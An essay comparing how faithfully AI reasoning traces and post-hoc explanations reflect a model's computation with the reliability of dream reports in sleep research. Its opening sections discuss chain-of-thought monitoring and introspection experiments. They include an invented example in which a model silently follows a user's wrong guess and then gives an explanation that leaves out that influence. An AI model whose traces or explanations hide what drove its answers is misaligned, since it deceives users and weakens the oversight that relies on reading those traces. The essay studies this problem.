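# Concurrent and retrospective reports: what sleep research suggests about the faithfulness of AI reasoning traces

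## Reasoning traces, explanations and the timing of a report

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give two accounts of how it reached an answer. Many current models work on the problem in writing before they answer, and this text is called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. A user can also ask the model afterwards why it answered as it did, and the reply is a *post-hoc explanation*. Both read like descriptions of a thought process, but either may differ from the computation that produced the answer. This matters for AI safety because some ways of supervising these systems depend on a person or a second model reading the trace for signs of trouble. Sleep researchers face a similar difficulty, since they learn about dreams mostly from people who have already woken up.

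### How a model produces text

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process with the longer text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text so far, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ appends the new token. The same loop produces the trace, the answer and any later explanation, and nothing in it sets the trace apart as a record of the rest.

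The model turns each token in a sequence into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them, before choosing the next token. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain, partly because they are hard to decode.

Tokens affect one another through a step called attention. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that, roughly, the query represents the information a token needs, the key represents what it offers, and the value represents the content it contributes. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and blends their values, giving more weight to closer matches. To avoid recomputing the keys and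 values of past tokens, the model saves them at every layer in what *Beyond Speedup* (2026) and other technical papers call the KV cache. These saved keys and values are the model's *stored activations*.

When a model writes the fiftieth word of a trace, it can draw on the visible text and on cached internal results from earlier words, many of which never appeared as text. If nobody has tampered with the model, these could be counted as one source because, as Levy and colleagues point out, the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. But a human reader of the text doesn't see the cached results, and an experiment can change them without changing the text.

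Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a 64-layer open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, could report an earlier change to its internal activations. They added a vector representing a concept, such as cats, to the model's middle layers while it processed a scripted first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Without the document, the probabilities were 0.2% and 0.3%. The result leaves open whether the model has self-knowledge, but the conversation's words were the same with and without the injection, so the difference came from the stored activations.

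Levy and colleagues use an analogy to explain why a trace can fail to describe the computation behind it. Someone has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds, and can add only one word before each reset. They would write down intermediate results in whatever shorthand worked and leave out most of the mental arithmetic in between, so an onlooker could easily misread the board. Levy and colleagues make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that computes 42 first writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs those values to compute the next term, but the list does not reveal the formula. The program could even add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when it reads them back. It would work just as well, but the list would mislead anyone who assumed the written numbers were the actual terms.

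On hard problems, the written reasoning still contributes to the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that activations flow only upward through the layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the trace at some point. They also expect models to use words in roughly their ordinary senses, because models learned from human writing. Levy and colleagues, however, think intricate private encodings are likely. This disagreement matters less for easy questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing any steps.

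### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the shortest day, gives Earth, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune as the options, and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's Saturn." The right answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours, while Saturn takes about ten and a half.

The model writes in its trace that the giant planets spin faster than the rocky ones, that fast rotation flattens a planet, and that Saturn is the most flattened planet, so Saturn has the shortest day. It then answers Saturn. The trace doesn't mention the user's remark. When the user asks why it chose Saturn, the model replies that it relied on what astronomers know about rotation and planetary shape.

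The premises are true, but the inference fails because Saturn is also the least dense planet, and so bulges more at a given speed. A reader who spots this mistake still does not know where the answer came from. The model may have reached Saturn by reasoning about flattening, or it may have taken Saturn from the user's remark and found the flattening argument afterwards. The remark could influence the answer without appearing in the trace. While processing the remark, the model computes activations that link "Saturn" with "answer". Those activations stay in the cache, and the model can draw on them when it writes each word of the trace.

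### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace or explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from *plausibility*, how convincing an account is to people. An account can have either property without the other. In their example, a system has a separate component for writing explanations, and its developers train that component on explanations written by people. The component learns to write convincing explanations, but nothing in the training ties them to the system's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case when someone acts on it. For instance, a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the accompanying explanation for the actual basis for the prediction.

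*Correctness* is also distinct, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) separates whether the final answer was right from whether the trace was a valid derivation of it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace valid when each step holds under the rules of its subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Someone can check all this without knowing anything about the model, whereas faithfulness is a claim about the model. Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for the answer, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023).

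Small changes to the planet question show that these properties can occur separately. In one version, the user says "I'm fairly sure it's Jupiter" instead, and the model writes a trace that gives both rotation periods accurately and answers Jupiter. The trace is correct but unfaithful if the same model answers Saturn whenever the remark is absent and would have answered Jupiter here whatever periods it wrote down, because the periods did not decide the answer. In another version, the user makes no remark. The model reasons from flattening and answers Saturn, but switches to Jupiter when an experimenter edits the trace to make Jupiter the most flattened planet. The unedited trace looks faithful even though it is wrong. Nwadike and colleagues allow for this case.

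A coherent trace is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) ran seven models on four benchmarks and used a classifier to flag contradictions between consecutive sentences of each trace. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the resulting coherence score had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. With only 28 data points and a rough classifier, the study could have missed a modest correlation, and it did not measure faithfulness.

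Researchers also differ over how much a faithful trace has to contain. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) requires the trace to consistently reflect how the model computes the information relevant to its reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues require it to reflect the intermediate information the model relied on, and suggest testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. They also discuss an objection from Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many faithfulness tests require a trace to mention every influence, although an influence can work through the trace without being named. In the planet example, the user's remark might have led the model to look for facts in Saturn's favour, and the flattening argument, once written, might then have determined the answer. Such a trace would be incomplete but not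 false, though the user would presumably still want to know that their own guess had prompted the argument.

It helps to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do and as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) does after them. The degree is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test is therefore a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

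### Recordings and reports

Evidence about a computation can come from an instrument or from the system itself, and a system can report during the process or after it. A *concurrent recording* is a measurement that an outside instrument takes while the process runs, without asking the subject anything. A *concurrent report* is the subject's own account, given while the process runs. Psychologists collect such reports with the think-aloud method, in which people talk as they solve problems. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) connects this method with the work of Newell, Simon and Ericsson. A *retrospective report* is an account the subject gives after the process has ended. A reasoning trace has the timing of a concurrent report and a post-hoc explanation that of a retrospective one, although a trace that the model writes after internally settling on its answer would not really be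 concurrent.

For a language model, a concurrent recording means saving the activations and analysing them, often with a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from them. In the planet example, the probe would predict the model's final answer. If it predicts Saturn with high confidence at the end of the prompt, before the trace has begun, the flattening argument probably came too late to affect the answer. If its prediction shifts between Jupiter and Saturn until the sentence about flattening, the argument appears to have influenced the answer. A recording like this can show when the model reached its answer but cannot by itself show why, because a probe detects information in the activations without showing whether the model uses it. To test whether the user's remark caused the early "Saturn", the experimenter would have to run the question again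 without the remark.

The trace, as a concurrent report, is most informative when it mentions the user's remark. A line such as "the user thinks it's Saturn, so I'll go with that" would be strong evidence, though not quite proof, that the remark influenced the answer. A trace that omits the remark is much less informative, because the omission is equally consistent with a model that ignored the remark and with one that followed it. Korbak and colleagues, who favour monitoring traces, accept that traces represent the reasoning incompletely. Experimenters can learn more by planting remarks of their own and comparing the answers with what the traces mention.

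The explanation afterwards is the hardest of these to interpret, because a model can produce a good one in several ways. It can reread its own trace, which is still in the conversation. It can use general knowledge of how people justify answers about planets. Or it can draw on stored activations from the moment of the decision, the only route that would give it something an outside reader lacks. To address this problem, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, alters a known part of a model's computation and asks the model what changed, either before it has written anything or after it has finished its task. One version of the delayed question removes the task and the model's own output from the context, so that the model cannot answer by rereading. A separate copy of the model sees only the visible output, and a report has to beat that copy's guesses before it counts as evidence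 of more than what can be inferred from the output. The same check would work on the planet question. If we showed a second model the whole conversation and asked why the first one chose Saturn, it would very likely mention flattening too, in which case the first model's explanation would give no evidence of access to its own workings.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) adds the condition that an accurate report must also be grounded, meaning that it would have been different had the internal state been different. A model that describes itself as a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating a sentence from its training. Researchers call a false account that sounds sincere but lacks this grounding a *confabulation*. Lindsey finds that models sometimes use activations from before their previous reply when judging whether they meant to give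 it, so grounded reports after the fact are possible in principle, though experiments would have to show how often they occur.

### The sleep researcher's problem

Scarpelli, Alfonsi and colleagues (2022), in *What about dreams?*, point out that dream researchers actually study dream recall, because all their evidence about a dream comes from a person who is now awake. Konkoly and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, describe reports given after waking as often distorted or fragmentary, with considerable doubt about when the events in them happened. The review *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (2026) notes that when someone reports no dream, researchers cannot tell whether the person did not dream or failed to store or retrieve the dream.

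Much of this also applies to the computation behind "Saturn". As with a dream, the listener gets a fluent account of a process they did not see. The account may be a reconstruction, and an omission can mean either that nothing happened or that what happened was not reported. In both cases, it is natural to vary the timing of the report and to take measurements while the process runs. One large difference is that an experimenter with access to a model can save all its activations and run the same question again with one sentence removed, but nobody can rerun a dream. Another is that the model still has the full transcript when it explains itself, while a sleeper wakes with a memory that is already fading. If the model's explanation is wrong, forgetting is therefore a less likely cause than never having had access to the relevant facts. No published study appears to have applied sleep-laboratory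 methods to reasoning traces, so the comparison remains an analogy that needs testing.

The analogy is about the accuracy of reports. Dreams are experiences, but the planet example does not depend on whether models have experiences too. In either case, an experimenter can investigate whether the user's remark changed the answer and whether the model's account reflects that. Ferrara likewise describes what the test measures as a matter of "information flow, not about consciousness or self-awareness".

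## Dream reports collected after waking

Psychologists collect dream reports in three ways, which differ mainly in how long the dreamer waits before reporting. In questionnaires and interviews, people look back over their dreams in general. These methods are quick and suit large samples. In a dream diary, people write down their dreams each morning. Scarpelli and colleagues consider diaries less prone to memory errors, but regard timed awakening as the most accurate method. In timed awakening, the sleeper spends a night in a laboratory while instruments record brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. An experimenter wakes the sleeper at a chosen moment and immediately asks what was going through their mind.

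The way researchers collect dream reports can change what they find. Between about 1930 and 1960, most researchers believed that people dreamt largely in black and white, and in the 1960s opinion swung to colour. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thought it unlikely that dreams themselves had changed, and concluded that people know less about their dreams than they think. Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, points out that the swing coincided with a move from questionnaires to laboratory awakenings. The only analysis of colour words in individual dream reports from the 1940s found no difference from later reports, though people's general opinion about dreaming had changed. However, another study found no significant difference between questionnaire answers and individual reports.

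### Why a shorter delay should help

Timed awakening is based on what Windt calls the *principle of temporal proximity*, which is that a report is more trustworthy the sooner it follows the dream. One reason is that people forget their dreams. They describe a dream after 80 to 90% of awakenings from REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, which they enter several times a night. Yet Rosen (2013) observes in *What I make up when I wake up* that they rarely report more than one dream in the morning.

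A delay also gives people time to rework what they remember. Rosen describes a case from the dream researcher David Foulkes in which a sleeper, on waking from REM sleep, reported being chased but feeling no fear. In the morning, the same person said the chase had been frightening, perhaps because people expect a chase to be frightening. Retelling a dream can also fix one version of it in memory. In a study of 56 people, those who rehearsed their dream reports kept remembering the dream exactly as they had first reported it, while those who had not rehearsed recalled different parts at different times. Those who rehearsed seem to have been remembering their reports rather than the dream itself.

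A sleeper still has to be awake for some time to remember a dream in the morning. *Methodological Recommendations to Control for Factors Influencing Dream and Nightmare Recall* reports that when people who often recall dreams wake during the night, they stay awake for about two minutes on average. People who seldom recall dreams stay awake for just under one minute, which may be too short to move a dream into long-term memory. A laboratory awakening avoids much of this problem because the sleeper describes the dream straight away.

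A shorter delay helps only if the reporter had access to the events when they happened, and a language model explaining its answer may not have had that access.

### The first laboratory awakenings

In 1953, Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman described regular periods of rapid eye movement during sleep. When they woke people during these periods, people reported detailed dreams, usually with visual imagery, after 20 of 27 awakenings. Windt notes that the early researchers trusted reports of dreaming and of not dreaming equally, and treated both as direct evidence about the preceding sleep.

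William Dement and Kleitman published a larger study in 1957 with nine participants, five of whom were studied intensively. A doorbell woke them, and they described any dream into a recorder by the bed. According to Simply Psychology's *Dement and Kleitman (1957)*, the participants recalled a dream after 152 of 191 awakenings from REM sleep but only 11 of 160 from other stages.

Dement and Kleitman also tested whether sleepers could judge how long they had been dreaming. Asking for an estimate to the nearest minute didn't work, so they woke each sleeper either 5 or 15 minutes after a REM period began and asked which it had been. *Time for actions in lucid dreams* (Erlacher, Schädlich and colleagues, 2014) reports that sleepers chose correctly after 92 of 111 awakenings (83%), compared with about half expected from guessing. They were right 45 times out of 51 after 5 minutes and 47 times out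 of 60 after 15. Longer REM periods also went with longer dream reports, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.71.

Other researchers replicated these results, though Erlacher and colleagues mention a study in which time in very emotional or bizarre dreams seemed to run many times faster than real time. In *Dream time and real time*, Koulack (1968) ran a more specific test by applying electric shocks to sleepers' wrists. When a shock appeared in a dream, the sleeper had to judge whether 30 seconds or 3 minutes had passed between the shock and waking, and sleepers could tell the difference.

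If people invented their dreams on waking, they would have no basis for these judgments, so the reports carried some information about the preceding minutes. But that information might be limited to duration, because a person could judge the length of a dream well and still misremember the plot.

Later researchers found a less sharp contrast between REM and other sleep, with people reporting experiences after up to 70% of non-REM awakenings (Stucky, 2025, *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*). Foulkes argued that the earlier contrast was partly due to the question "What were you dreaming?" He instead asked "What was going through your mind?", which invites people to mention a passing thought as well as a story. Across recent studies, Stucky found no significant difference between the results of the two questions. Some researchers may explain beforehand that "dream" covers any mental activity,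 which would hide the effect of the wording.

### White dreams and serial awakenings

Some sleepers wake with the impression that they were just dreaming but cannot recall any content. Researchers call this a *white dream*. White dreams complicate any simple count of dreams, because the person reports an experience but cannot describe it.

Stucky reviewed 69 awakening studies from 2000 to 2024 and averaged how often each kind of report occurred. Non-REM sleep runs from N1, the lightest stage, to N3, the deepest. Only 22 of the studies counted white dreams separately, so the rows do not add up to exactly 100%.

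| Stage before waking | Content recalled | White dream | No experience reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 83.4% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| Non-REM overall | 59.5% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| N1 | 84.9% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| N2 | 53.2% | 22.0% | 35.9% |
| N3 | 50.8% | 28.9% | 21.1% |

N3, the deepest stage of sleep, did not differ significantly from N2 on any of the three measures.

Most of these studies used *serial awakenings*, in which the experimenter wakes the same person several times in a night. For example, in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) woke 44 healthy adults from N2 sleep a total of 1,024 times. Each participant spent four nights in the laboratory wearing a cap of 256 electrodes. Beforehand, the experimenters went through every definition in the questionnaire with the participants, who practised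 answering it at home each morning for a week.

The experimenters aimed for 8 to 12 awakenings a night. They waited for five minutes of stable N2 sleep, avoided the ten minutes after any REM period, and then sounded a 1.5-second alarm. A recorded voice asked what had been going through the sleeper's mind just before waking. Sleepers reported some content after 432 awakenings, a white dream after 364 and no experience after 228.

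When sleepers reported a white dream, the recording then asked whether they felt they had forgotten something rich and detailed. In about 70% of cases they did not, which fits the idea that many white dreams are faint experiences that left little to remember. When sleepers reported nothing, the recording asked whether they had felt a bare sense of being present or of time passing, and about half the time they said yes.

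About half of the blank reports changed category after one extra question. The question may have helped people notice something too slight to mention, or it may have suggested the experience to them. People rated their sleep as shallowest when they reported a bare sense of presence and as deeper when they reported nothing at all, which is some evidence that the two answers mean different things. But the same half-awake person gave both the report and the sleep rating, so the rating is not an independent check.

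Serial awakening breaks up the night, which may alter later dreams, and sleepers may describe an experience from an earlier sleep stage. Michalak and colleagues told participants to report only the last experience before the alarm. They found no significant effect of the time since the last REM or N3 period on the dreams people described.

### How the waking procedure changes the report

After adjusting for sleep stage and other features of the studies, Stucky found that recall was about 10 percentage points higher when experimenters woke sleepers by calling their names than when they used an alarm or another sound. This difference appeared only in non-REM sleep, where it was roughly 20 points. After the same adjustments, recall was about 14 points higher at home than in the laboratory, and about 9 points lower in studies that ran over several days than in single-day ones.

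Any dream happens before the experimenter wakes the person, so waking them by name rather than with an alarm cannot change whether they dreamt. Stucky infers that many reports of no dream come from forgetting. That seems right, and it suggests that the alarm in the 2026 study may have caused some of its 228 blank reports. But the comparison is between studies run by different laboratories, and several of the effects only just reached statistical significance. Few of the studies took place at home.

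A higher recall rate does not necessarily mean that people remember their dreams more accurately. Someone who wakes gently may remember more of a dream or may have more time to make one up, and either would raise the recall rate.

Stucky used a shared database to test whether individuals differed in their dream reports more than chance would predict, after allowing for age, sex and the study they took part in. They did in non-REM sleep, but not detectably in REM sleep. Some people may dream more in non-REM sleep, or they may be better at remembering or recognising faint experiences.

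Even when people are woken promptly, the questions they are asked can shape their reports. Windt cites a study by Merritt and colleagues in which people reported ten times as many emotions when they went through their dreams line by line as when they described them freely. An emotion missing from a free report may therefore have been present in the dream. It is harder to know whether the line-by-line questions also led people to report a few emotions they had not felt in the dream.

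### Malcolm: the report as the only criterion

Some philosophers have doubted that even a perfectly timed report could be evidence of an experience during sleep. Norman Malcolm made this argument in the late 1950s, and later directed it at Dement and Kleitman's work. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of a concept depends entirely on the criteria people use to apply it.
2. Nothing a sleeper does can be a criterion for dreaming, because someone who talks, moves about or answers a question is not sound asleep.
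3. The only criterion left is that the person, once awake, says they dreamt.
4. To be sound asleep is to be unconscious, so this statement cannot be a description of a conscious experience during sleep.

Malcolm argued that being afraid in a dream doesn't imply feeling fear while asleep, just as climbing a mountain in a dream doesn't imply climbing one while asleep. He treated reports of waking pain differently, because the person may have winced or groaned at the time. He concluded that researchers who used eye movements as a sign of dreaming had changed the concept and were studying something else.

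Critics have attacked nearly every step. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor replied to the first that people are justified in a belief when it belongs to a simple, plausible theory that predicts well, even without a single decisive criterion. On that view, eye movements and reports can support each other. Rosen answers the second by pointing out that scientists now define sleep by brain activity, so people with REM sleep behaviour disorder count as asleep even when they kick and punch during REM sleep.

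Thomas Nagel makes the simplest objection, which is that even if Malcolm is right about the word "experience", that is a fact about the word and leaves open what goes on in a sleeper's mind. This seems decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) reports that philosophers now tend to agree that dreams are experiences, and that physiological evidence supports this view.

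### Dennett: dreams that seem to anticipate their cause

The nineteenth-century French scholar Alfred Maury had a long dream about the French Revolution that ended at the guillotine. He woke to find that part of his bed had fallen on his neck, and concluded that the whole dream had formed at that moment. If the dream had started earlier, its story would have been heading for the guillotine before the bed fell on him.

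Daniel Dennett took up this puzzle in 1976. One of his examples comes from an experiment in which researchers dripped water on a man's back during REM sleep. On waking, the man reported that he had been singing in an opera when water fell on the soprano, and that he had run over, bent down to her and felt water dripping on his own back. Dennett's argument from such dreams has four steps:

1. The reported dream builds up to an event that matches an outside stimulus.
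2. If the sleeper experienced the dream in the order reported, the build-up began before the stimulus.
3. Sleepers cannot foresee a stimulus, and these dreams are too common to be coincidences.
4. Therefore, the sleeper did not experience the dream in the order reported.

Dennett's alternative is the *cassette theory*, which holds that the brain composes dreams unconsciously. When the sleeper wakes, the brain loads one into memory, like a cassette into a player, with an ending that suits whatever woke them. The person then remembers a dream they never experienced. Dennett mainly wanted to show that dream memories could not rule this theory out, because an inserted memory would feel exactly like a real one.

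Dreams of this kind are fairly weak evidence for cassettes. Dennett admitted that most of the examples are anecdotes. If some time passes between the stimulus and waking, part of the story can unfold after the stimulus in the ordinary way. The sleeper may also remember the events in the wrong order.

The claim that reports cannot settle the matter is much harder to answer. Dement and Kleitman's duration test counts against Maury, whose dream supposedly took no time, but not against Dennett, because a brain that spent 15 minutes composing a dream would presumably produce a longer cassette than one that spent 5. A cassette could also place Koulack's shock three minutes from the end. Windt shows that a determined sceptic can in the same way explain away brain scans and even the eye signals that some dreamers send during sleep, though Rosen thinks those signals refute the theory. In Windt's view,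 no experiment can rule out the cassette theory once we give reports no weight.

### Rosen: stories assembled on waking

Rosen accepts that people have experiences during sleep but denies that their reports of them are generally accurate. The argument for this *narrative fabrication thesis* starts from the fact that dreams are often bizarre and poorly remembered. People tend to make strange material more coherent when they recall it, and to fill gaps in their memory. Other witnesses or physical evidence can expose such changes in a waking memory, but nobody else saw the dream, and an absurd detail isn't evidence of error because dreams can be absurd. So a good part of a dream report may come from the waking mind without anyone being able to tell.

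This would explain Dennett's opera. Perhaps the dream contained no water until the man bent down, and he added the soprano's soaking on waking to make sense of the water. Rosen prefers "fabrication" to "confabulation" because not every inaccuracy is sincere. A person may leave out an embarrassing detail on purpose, or offer a guess while admitting that the memory is vague.

Rosen cites Frederic Bartlett's experiments with the story "The War of the Ghosts" as evidence of rationalisation. Many people who retold it from memory left out most or all of the supernatural events or replaced them with familiar ones. Another example is a habitual sleep talker who mumbled about a hat from India made by a camel driver. When experimenters woke him, he recalled only "one of those old sheep herder hats" and did not remember what it had been about.

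This is good evidence that accounts change over time, but weaker evidence about reports given within seconds of waking. Bartlett's readers retold the story months later, as Rosen acknowledges. The person who reported the chase dream changed their account between the night and the morning, which is as much a reason to collect reports early as to distrust them. The hat report came straight after waking, but the researchers were not sure that the unclear word in the sleep talk was "hat". Rosen concedes that current methods cannot establish how much people fabricate. In one proposed experiment, people would imagine a particular event before falling asleep, and researchers would check whether it appeared in their dream reports.

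### Windt: trust as the default

Windt argues that we should trust dream reports by default if researchers collect them promptly and under good conditions. The argument is an *inference to the best explanation*. People wake up and describe vivid experiences, and no other theory explains their reports as well as the theory that they had those experiences during sleep. We therefore have reason to believe the reports.

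The argument rests mainly on a comparison with rival theories. The cassette theory needs a special process that inserts memories of dreams, while the ordinary view needs only the memory people use when awake. Windt adds that some patients stop dreaming without becoming amnesic, and that some amnesic patients still report imagery as they fall asleep. Both facts would be surprising if dreaming were only a product of waking memory. The ordinary view also explains why brain activity before a dream report resembles brain activity during a similar waking experience.

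This does not prove the reports true, and Windt does not say it does, since a better explanation could replace this one. The default covers only reports made under ideal conditions, which have to be identified by experiment. Windt also notes that people who use one kind of report to discredit another are still trusting reports. For example, Schwitzgebel had to believe the individual dream reports from the 1940s to say that opinions about colour in dreams had changed while the dreams themselves had not.

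It also isn't obvious that people remember dreams worse than waking life. Windt cites a study that collected 1,748 reports from 16 people over 14 days, using a pager by day and a sleep monitor at night. Reports from REM sleep were the longest, ahead of those from active wakefulness, though a long report can still be wrong.

Windt's argument is stronger against Dennett than against Rosen, because sleepers who had real experiences and tidied them up on waking would also give vivid reports. The argument supports believing that a sleeper dreamt of a chase, but it gives less support to the reported order of events or to what the sleeper reports feeling. It is therefore sensible to treat a prompt report as good evidence that the sleeper experienced something and of roughly what it was, but to be more careful about the plot.

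Applying this default unchanged to language models would be a mistake. The argument depends on the need to explain why people who have been lying still with their eyes closed wake up with detailed stories. But we would expect a model to produce a fluent explanation whether or not it had any access to how it reached its answer, because it learned from a vast amount of human writing in which people explain themselves.

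### Disputes that need other evidence

A report of no dream is ambiguous however soon the experimenter asks. Gentler awakenings and better questions lead some people to report dreams they would otherwise have missed, but no procedure shows that the remaining people had no dream. Stucky makes the same point about all current awakening studies and adds that they do not establish exactly when a reported experience took place.

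Recordings of brain activity help only partly, because researchers learn which patterns go with dreaming by comparing recordings made before people report a dream with recordings made before they report none. If some of the people who report no dream have forgotten one, the comparison counts dreaming sleep as dreamless, and any later judgment based on it carries the same error.

An experimenter also cannot tell from waking reports whether Rosen or a more trusting view is right about the same dream. Suppose two people wake and describe the opera. One dreamt every event in that order, while the other dreamt only of bending down and getting wet. Their reports could be identical, and asking again would not help, since the second person may sincerely remember the soprano. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need evidence of the events from during the dream, such as a signal from the dreamer.

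## Signals and recordings made during a dream

Some people can signal from inside a dream. In a *lucid dream*, the dreamer knows that they are dreaming, and may also remember the experimenter's instruction and carry it out without waking. Most dreamers think what is happening to them is real and have no reason to signal, so the method leaves out the great majority of dreams.

### Eye signals from lucid dreamers

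REM sleep paralyses most of the body but spares the eyes. Before bed, the sleeper and the experimenter agree on a signal, usually a few full sweeps of the eyes from left to right. Electrodes beside the eyes pick up these sweeps, which stand out from the ordinary eye movements of REM sleep. The usual sleep recordings show whether the person was asleep at the time. Stephen LaBerge and colleagues used such signals to verify lucid dreams in 1981.

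A signal also shows when an event in a dream happened. *New strategies for the cognitive science of dreaming* (Mallett, Konkoly and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which people signalled and then counted, clenched their fists or did jumping jacks in the dream. In another study, people moved a hand in a circle and followed it with their eyes while awake with their eyes open, while awake with them closed, and in a lucid dream. In the dream their eyes moved smoothly, as they do when people watch a moving object rather than imagine one. Electrodes recorded these eye movements during sleep, so nobody could have made them up on waking.

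A lucid dreamer who sends the agreed signal during REM sleep seems to be a straightforward counterexample to Malcolm's claim that nothing a sleeper does can be a criterion for dreaming. Malcolm could only reply that such a person is not sound asleep.

Dennett's cassette theory is harder to refute. If someone marks an event while asleep and describes the same event afterwards, that counts against the theory, but a defender could say that the brain sent a well-rehearsed signal unconsciously and composed the memory later. This reply works best when the sleeper knew in advance exactly what to do, so a question the sleeper has never heard is a better test.

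### Questions put to sleeping people

In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, laboratories in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands each tried to converse with people in REM sleep. Thirty-six people took part. The American and Dutch teams spoke simple sums, and the sleepers answered with the matching number of left-right eye sweeps. The German team used flashing lights or tones to send sums in Morse code, which the participants had learned to decode at home.

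The French team worked with a 20-year-old man with narcolepsy, a disorder that can bring on REM sleep within minutes. He had about four lucid dreams a day. He answered yes or no by tensing his cheek or brow muscles, and in other tasks he counted taps on his hand or distinguished between spoken words.

The participants practised beforehand but did not know which questions they would be asked. In Germany, a computer generated the sums while the participant slept, so the experimenters did not know either.

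The teams tried to communicate in 57 sessions that included REM sleep, and the sleeper signalled a lucid dream in 15 of them (26%). The sleeper gave at least one correct answer in about half of those 15 sessions. The table covers all 158 questions the teams asked during these lucid dreams.

| Team | People | Questions | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
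| United States | 22 | 31 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 19 |
| Germany | 10 | 54 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 49 |
| France | 1 | 65 | 21 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 36 | 158 | 29 (18.4%) | 5 (3.2%) | 28 (17.7%) | 96 (60.8%) |

Three raters who did not know the expected answers judged each response alongside one of the experimenters. For eye signals, three of the four had to agree on the count. They marked a response as ambiguous if they agreed that the dreamer had answered but not on what the answer was, or if they were split on whether the dreamer had answered. Three sleep experts separately scored the sleep stage without knowing when the questions had been asked. All three scored REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers.

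The sleepers were probably not guessing, though the numbers are small. The sums had at least four possible answers, so guessing should have produced about three wrong answers for every right one. Across the three teams that used sums, sleepers gave eight right answers and three wrong ones.

As a control, the American and German teams asked 379 questions during REM sleep when the sleeper neither signalled lucidity nor reported it afterwards. They got one correct response, one incorrect response and 11 ambiguous ones, and the other 366 questions got no response. Comparing these figures with those from lucid dreams would be misleading if lucid dreamers moved their eyes or faces more than other sleepers. To check this, the French team marked 28 moments of a lucid dream when nobody was asking a question. The raters found no signal at any of them, though all 28 came from one person.

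The same man also gave 21 of the 29 correct answers. Five other people gave the remaining eight, and most participants never answered a question correctly. The study is therefore strong evidence that such exchanges can happen, but it gives little indication of how often they would happen in other people.

Another doubt is whether these people were fully asleep. The teams used the standard criteria for REM sleep, but concede that parts of the brain may be awake while others are in REM sleep. One American participant said he had lost control of his muscles and heard blood roaring in his ears, which could describe sleep paralysis, a state often placed between REM sleep and waking. He answered two sums and then failed to respond to two more. The team takes his failure to respond as a sign that he was asleep, since someone half awake would probably have answered all four.

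The cassette theory is harder to defend when sleepers correctly answer new sums. To do so, a sleeper has to take in the question, work out the answer and remember how to signal it. A defender of the theory must claim that an unconscious process does all of this and then creates a memory of having done it consciously. Nothing rules that out, but the simpler explanation is that these people were having roughly the experiences they described.

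These results don't directly extend to ordinary dreams, since the 379 control trials produced almost no responses. If people have experiences in lucid REM sleep, it is more plausible that they also have them in other REM sleep, but that is an inference from an unusual group. Mallett and colleagues list whether findings from lucid dreams generalise as an open question. The signals also leave most of Rosen's doubts about the plot unresolved, because a correct answer to a sum doesn't show whether the party or car in the dream was as the dreamer later described it.

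### When the report and the record disagree

The teams usually woke people after a successful exchange and asked what they had dreamt. Most remembered receiving questions. One person heard them as if from a car radio, and the French participant heard them at a party, like a film narrator's voice. But some people forgot the exchange, and others misremembered it.

The clearest example is a 35-year-old German participant who dreamt he was alone in a medical practice when the lights began to flicker. The team was sending "4 minus 0" in Morse code with red and green flashes. He recognised a message and signalled 4, which was correct. On waking, he reported the message as "4 plus 0".

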